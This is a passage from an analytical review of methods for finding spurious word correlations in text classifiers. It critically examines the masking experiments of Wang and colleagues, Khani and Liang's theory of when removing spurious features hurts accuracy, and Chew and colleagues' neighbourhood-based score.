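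Wang and colleagues did measure recall in a test on a different task, in which BERT had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The data came from Pruthi and colleagues, who had removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians so that a model would learn to rely on gender. Pruthi and colleagues also provided a list of words that a good model should ignore. Wang and colleagues dropped two that didn't occur in the data, which left 12: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "himself", "herself" and five spellings of titles like "Ms."

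Six of the method's top ten words were on this list: "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his". The other four were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices". The top 50 contained nine of the 12 listed words, a recall of 75 percent. If only listed words count as correct, precision at 50 was 18 percent, but some of the other 41 words may also have been spurious.

This is a good result for the importance scores, but it doesn't seem to test the comparison between datasets, because Wang and colleagues mention only one dataset for this task, with 17,629 biographies for training and 2,519 for evaluation. A second dataset might have made the result worse. Most surgeons are men, so another set of biographies would probably link "he" with surgeons too, and subtracting its scores could have pushed "he" down the list.

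The test was also fairly easy. The researchers had deliberately made the correlation much stronger, and pronouns are among the most frequent words in a biography, so the penalty for rare words hardly affects them. Names like "Spielberg" are harder to detect in film reviews because they occur less often and their correlations are weaker.

### Accuracy on other kinds of reviews

If the flagged words mislead a classifier, masking them should help it on new kinds of text. Wang and colleagues masked them in the training data only, at test time only, or in both. Masking only at test time requires no retraining. They masked only words that the judges had confirmed, so the results reflect the method combined with human checking. For SST-2, that would be 16 words if they came from the final top 50.

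The table gives accuracy in percent for classifiers trained on one kind of review and tested on another.

| Training data | Test data | No masking | Test only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| SST-2 | Electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen | SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen | Electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
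| Electronics | SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics | Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

Masking in both training and testing raised accuracy by an average of 0.43 points. The largest gain was 1.37 points, when training on kitchen reviews and testing on SST-2. Accuracy fell by 0.56 points when training on SST-2 and testing on electronics. Masking at test time alone made almost no difference on average.

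The kitchen classifier was about 27 points worse on film sentences than on electronics reviews, and masking recovered only 1.4 of those points. Either the method missed most of the spurious words that matter, or most of the loss comes from film critics' unfamiliar opinion words. It isn't possible to tell which from these figures.

The two largest gains may also be partly luck. The SST-2 percentages are consistent with a test set of 872 sentences, the size of that dataset's development set. On that many sentences, 1.37 points would be 12 more correct answers, and the electronics classifier's 1.03 points would be nine. An accuracy of about 70 percent measured on 872 sentences has a standard error of 1.5 points. Comparing two models on the same sentences is more precise, but results also vary slightly when the same model is trained twice. Wang and colleagues report one figure per setting, with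 no repeated runs or error bars. Unlike Wang and Culotta, they also didn't mask random words for comparison.

### The misclassified kitchen reviews

Wang and colleagues also tested masking on kitchen reviews that contained at least one confirmed spurious word. The original model classified 99.15 percent of these correctly. The reviews it misclassified formed a hard subset, so its accuracy on that subset was zero by definition.

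| Masking | All reviews with a spurious word | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.15 | 0.0 |
| Test only | 99.21 | 0.18 |
| Training only | 99.15 | 0.24 |
| Both | 99.15 | 0.24 |

The first column is in percent, but the second must be in proportions, so 0.24 means that masking in training corrected 24 percent of the original errors. If the hard subset came from the 10,000 kitchen reviews that the study used for evaluation, it had at most 85 reviews, and 0.24 percent of 85 is less than one review.

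The retrained model corrected some of the original model's errors but made as many new ones, so accuracy on all the reviews stayed at 99.15 percent. Any retrained model would get some of the reviews in the subset right, even without masking, because the subset contains only reviews that the original model got wrong.

Masking at test time is more informative because it leaves the model unchanged. Hiding the spurious words corrected 18 percent of the errors and raised accuracy by 0.06 points. These figures imply that the model changed its answer on only about one review in 400, although every review contained a word that the method had flagged and the judges had confirmed as spurious. The kitchen classifier evidently didn't need these words for most reviews from its own domain, though it might still rely on them in less clear ones. The results suggest that a word can receive high attention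 and be judged spurious without being an important cause of errors.

### The gender gap

Masking had a larger effect on the biographies. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gap between men and women in percentage points.

| Masking | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test only | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
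| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking only during training cut the gap from 5.48 to 0.86 points, and Wang and colleagues describe the resulting model as fairer. But overall accuracy fell from 97.46 to 92.66 percent. The gap narrowed mainly because accuracy dropped by 7.1 points for women and only slightly for men.

Some loss of accuracy is expected if the evaluation data has the same artificial imbalance as the training data. Nearly all the women would then be physicians, so a classifier could label most of them correctly using gender alone. Results for female surgeons and male physicians, whom such a classifier mislabels, would be the most relevant, but the study doesn't report them separately.

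With masking in both training and testing, overall accuracy and the gap both returned almost to their original levels. The model may have picked up gender from first names or other words that weren't masked. Or it may never have needed gender much, and masking in training alone did harm because the test texts then contained words the model had not seen during fine-tuning. Without results for the rare combinations of gender and occupation, it's hard to say which explanation is right.

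### When removing a spurious feature does harm

Even a correctly identified spurious feature can be worth keeping. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) prove this for linear models with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

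In the simplest example, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are genuine features. The spurious feature s equals z₁ + αz₂, so it adds no information beyond the genuine ones. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and a target of 2.

- Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2. It gives z₂ a weight of zero because it has never seen that feature vary.
- With s, the model gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since s contains αz₂, the model now in effect gives z₂ a weight of α.

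The correct weight for z₂ is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, it is closer to 2 than 0 is, so removing s increases the error on new data where z₂ varies. If α is outside this range, removing s reduces that error.

In film reviews, z₁ might stand for "great" and z₂ for "gripping", a word that never occurred in training. A positive weight on a director's name helps the classifier with reviews it could not otherwise classify if critics who call a film gripping also tend to name its director, but it causes errors if critics tend to name directors in unfavourable reviews instead.

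Khani and Liang also give a general condition for when removing s increases the error. Let w be the weight that training gives to s, and let c be the weight on s that would best predict whatever the training data didn't cover. The error increases exactly when w lies between zero and 2c. Since c depends on data that the analyst hasn't seen, the correlation between s and the label is not enough to decide whether to remove s. This is still true when the data is balanced so that s and the label are independent.

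They also show that removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another. In one example, two spurious features each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1. This makes low recall a practical problem for masking. If an analyst masks "burgers" but the method missed "patio", the retrained classifier may rely on "patio" more than before.

Khani and Liang tested removal on real text by replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", in comments labelled for toxicity. Average accuracy over 50 runs fell only from 90.1 to 89.0 percent, but the effects on individual groups were much larger. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments and fell by 40 on toxic ones. The range of accuracies across the 17 terms shrank from 20.5 to 1.8 points for harmless comments and from 70.1 to 28.4 for toxic ones. Some of the lost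 accuracy may not be a real loss, because the annotators had labelled comments like "username is gay" as toxic.

These classifiers learned from only 500 labelled comments. In a related test with images, the accuracy lost by removing a spurious feature shrank as the training data grew. Wang and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of reviews, so this loss may explain little of their drop in accuracy from SST-2 to electronics. But a fall in accuracy after masking doesn't prove that the masked words were genuine.

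### A score based on a word's neighbours

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, look for spurious words without a second dataset. They compare a language model before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model has seen no sentiment labels, so it should represent "Spielberg" as a name. If fine-tuning teaches it to treat the name as praise, the name's representation should move closer to words of praise. The score measures this in four steps:

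1. Give the original model each word in its vocabulary on its own, and record the vector that it produces.
2. Find the 100 words whose vectors are most similar to that of the word being tested.
3. Do the same with the fine-tuned model.
4. Use a sentiment classifier to estimate the probability that each neighbour is positive, and calculate how much these probabilities changed.

If f is the classifier's probability, and nᵢ and n′ᵢ are the word's i-th neighbours before and after fine-tuning, the score is

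(1/100) Σ |f(nᵢ) − f(n′ᵢ)|

In a model fine-tuned on SST-2, 92 percent of the occurrences of "spielberg" had the same label. Before fine-tuning, its neighbours included "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "goldberg". Afterwards, they included "exquisite", "dedicated" and "remarkable".

In a controlled test, Chew and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews filtered so that "movie" appeared only in negative reviews and "book" only in positive ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, "movie" scored 67.4, compared with 0.09 after fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews. "Film" scored 0.03 in both cases. The model had learned a false association for "movie" without extending it to the near-synonym "film". This supports the assumption behind the synonym test, at least when both words are common and only one has a misleading correlation.

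A shared artefact can't cancel out here, but the score has other weaknesses. For real data, Chew and colleagues had no unbiased classifier for step 4, so they used the fine-tuned model, which may have the biases they were looking for. Genuine sentiment words can also score high. Language models often represent "good" and "bad" as similar because people use them in similar sentences. Fine-tuning for sentiment should separate them, which changes their neighbours too.

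The table compares precision on SST-2 with that of Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood score | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Cross-dataset comparison alone | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Comparison and synonym test | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Chew and colleagues compare their figures with the last row and claim only similar precision without the need for several datasets. The neighbourhood score looks better than that, especially next to the comparison alone, but the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion. Chew and colleagues used RoBERTa and took the BERT figures from the earlier paper without running that method again. (Their 0.53 also can't be exact for 50 words, since 26 words would give 0.52 and 27 would give 0.54.)

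The judging also differed. Three people judged each word in both studies, but Chew and colleagues asked whether the word was "causally related to the labels", with "amazing" as an example of a related word and "computer" as an unrelated one. The instructions they quote include no sample sentences, and without context people may be quicker to dismiss a word like "sleeps" or "bottom". The judges confirmed both of those words as spurious, along with "not". A random selection of words would probably also get a high score on this question.

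Chew and colleagues inserted no artificial correlations into the Amazon reviews or toxic comments for this test. Precision at 50 was 0.40 on the reviews and 0.43 on the comments. The judges therefore considered about half or more of the flagged words genuine, so the neighbourhood score also needs human checking.

Chew and colleagues also propose limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model, which doesn't require a list of spurious words. They tested this on the filtered Amazon reviews, where "book" and "movie" predicted the label perfectly. On unfiltered reviews containing either word, the model with ordinary fine-tuning was 53.3 percent accurate, close to guessing. Penalising changes to the model's parameters raised accuracy to 91.3 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for training on unfiltered data. These figures are averages over three runs. The improvement is far larger than any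 Wang and colleagues got from masking, but the artificial correlations were also far stronger than those in ordinary reviews, which left much more room for improvement.

### Tests on newer models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of Wang and colleagues' tests on newer models. Their sentiment results therefore still rest on tests of BERT, a 2018 model.

Ravuru and Srivastava discuss the method but did not test it. They compared their own way of finding spurious patterns with simpler ones on toxic comments. They used each set of patterns to build balanced training groups, retrained BERT's last layer on them, and measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups defined by label and identity. That accuracy was 59.0 percent without retraining, 64.8 percent with the ten words most strongly associated with a label, all of them insults, and 71.8 percent with their own patterns.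 With another way of correcting the model, however, the simple word statistics did better than their patterns, at 69.3 percent against 66.0. A gain in accuracy therefore depends on how the analyst uses a list of suspected patterns as well as on the list itself, so masking is an indirect test of cross-dataset comparison.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied a related idea to a different task, detecting malicious prompts. Fomin trained detectors on the internal representations of newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and classed 28 to 44 percent of the top features as shortcuts because their weights depended on particular datasets being in the training data.
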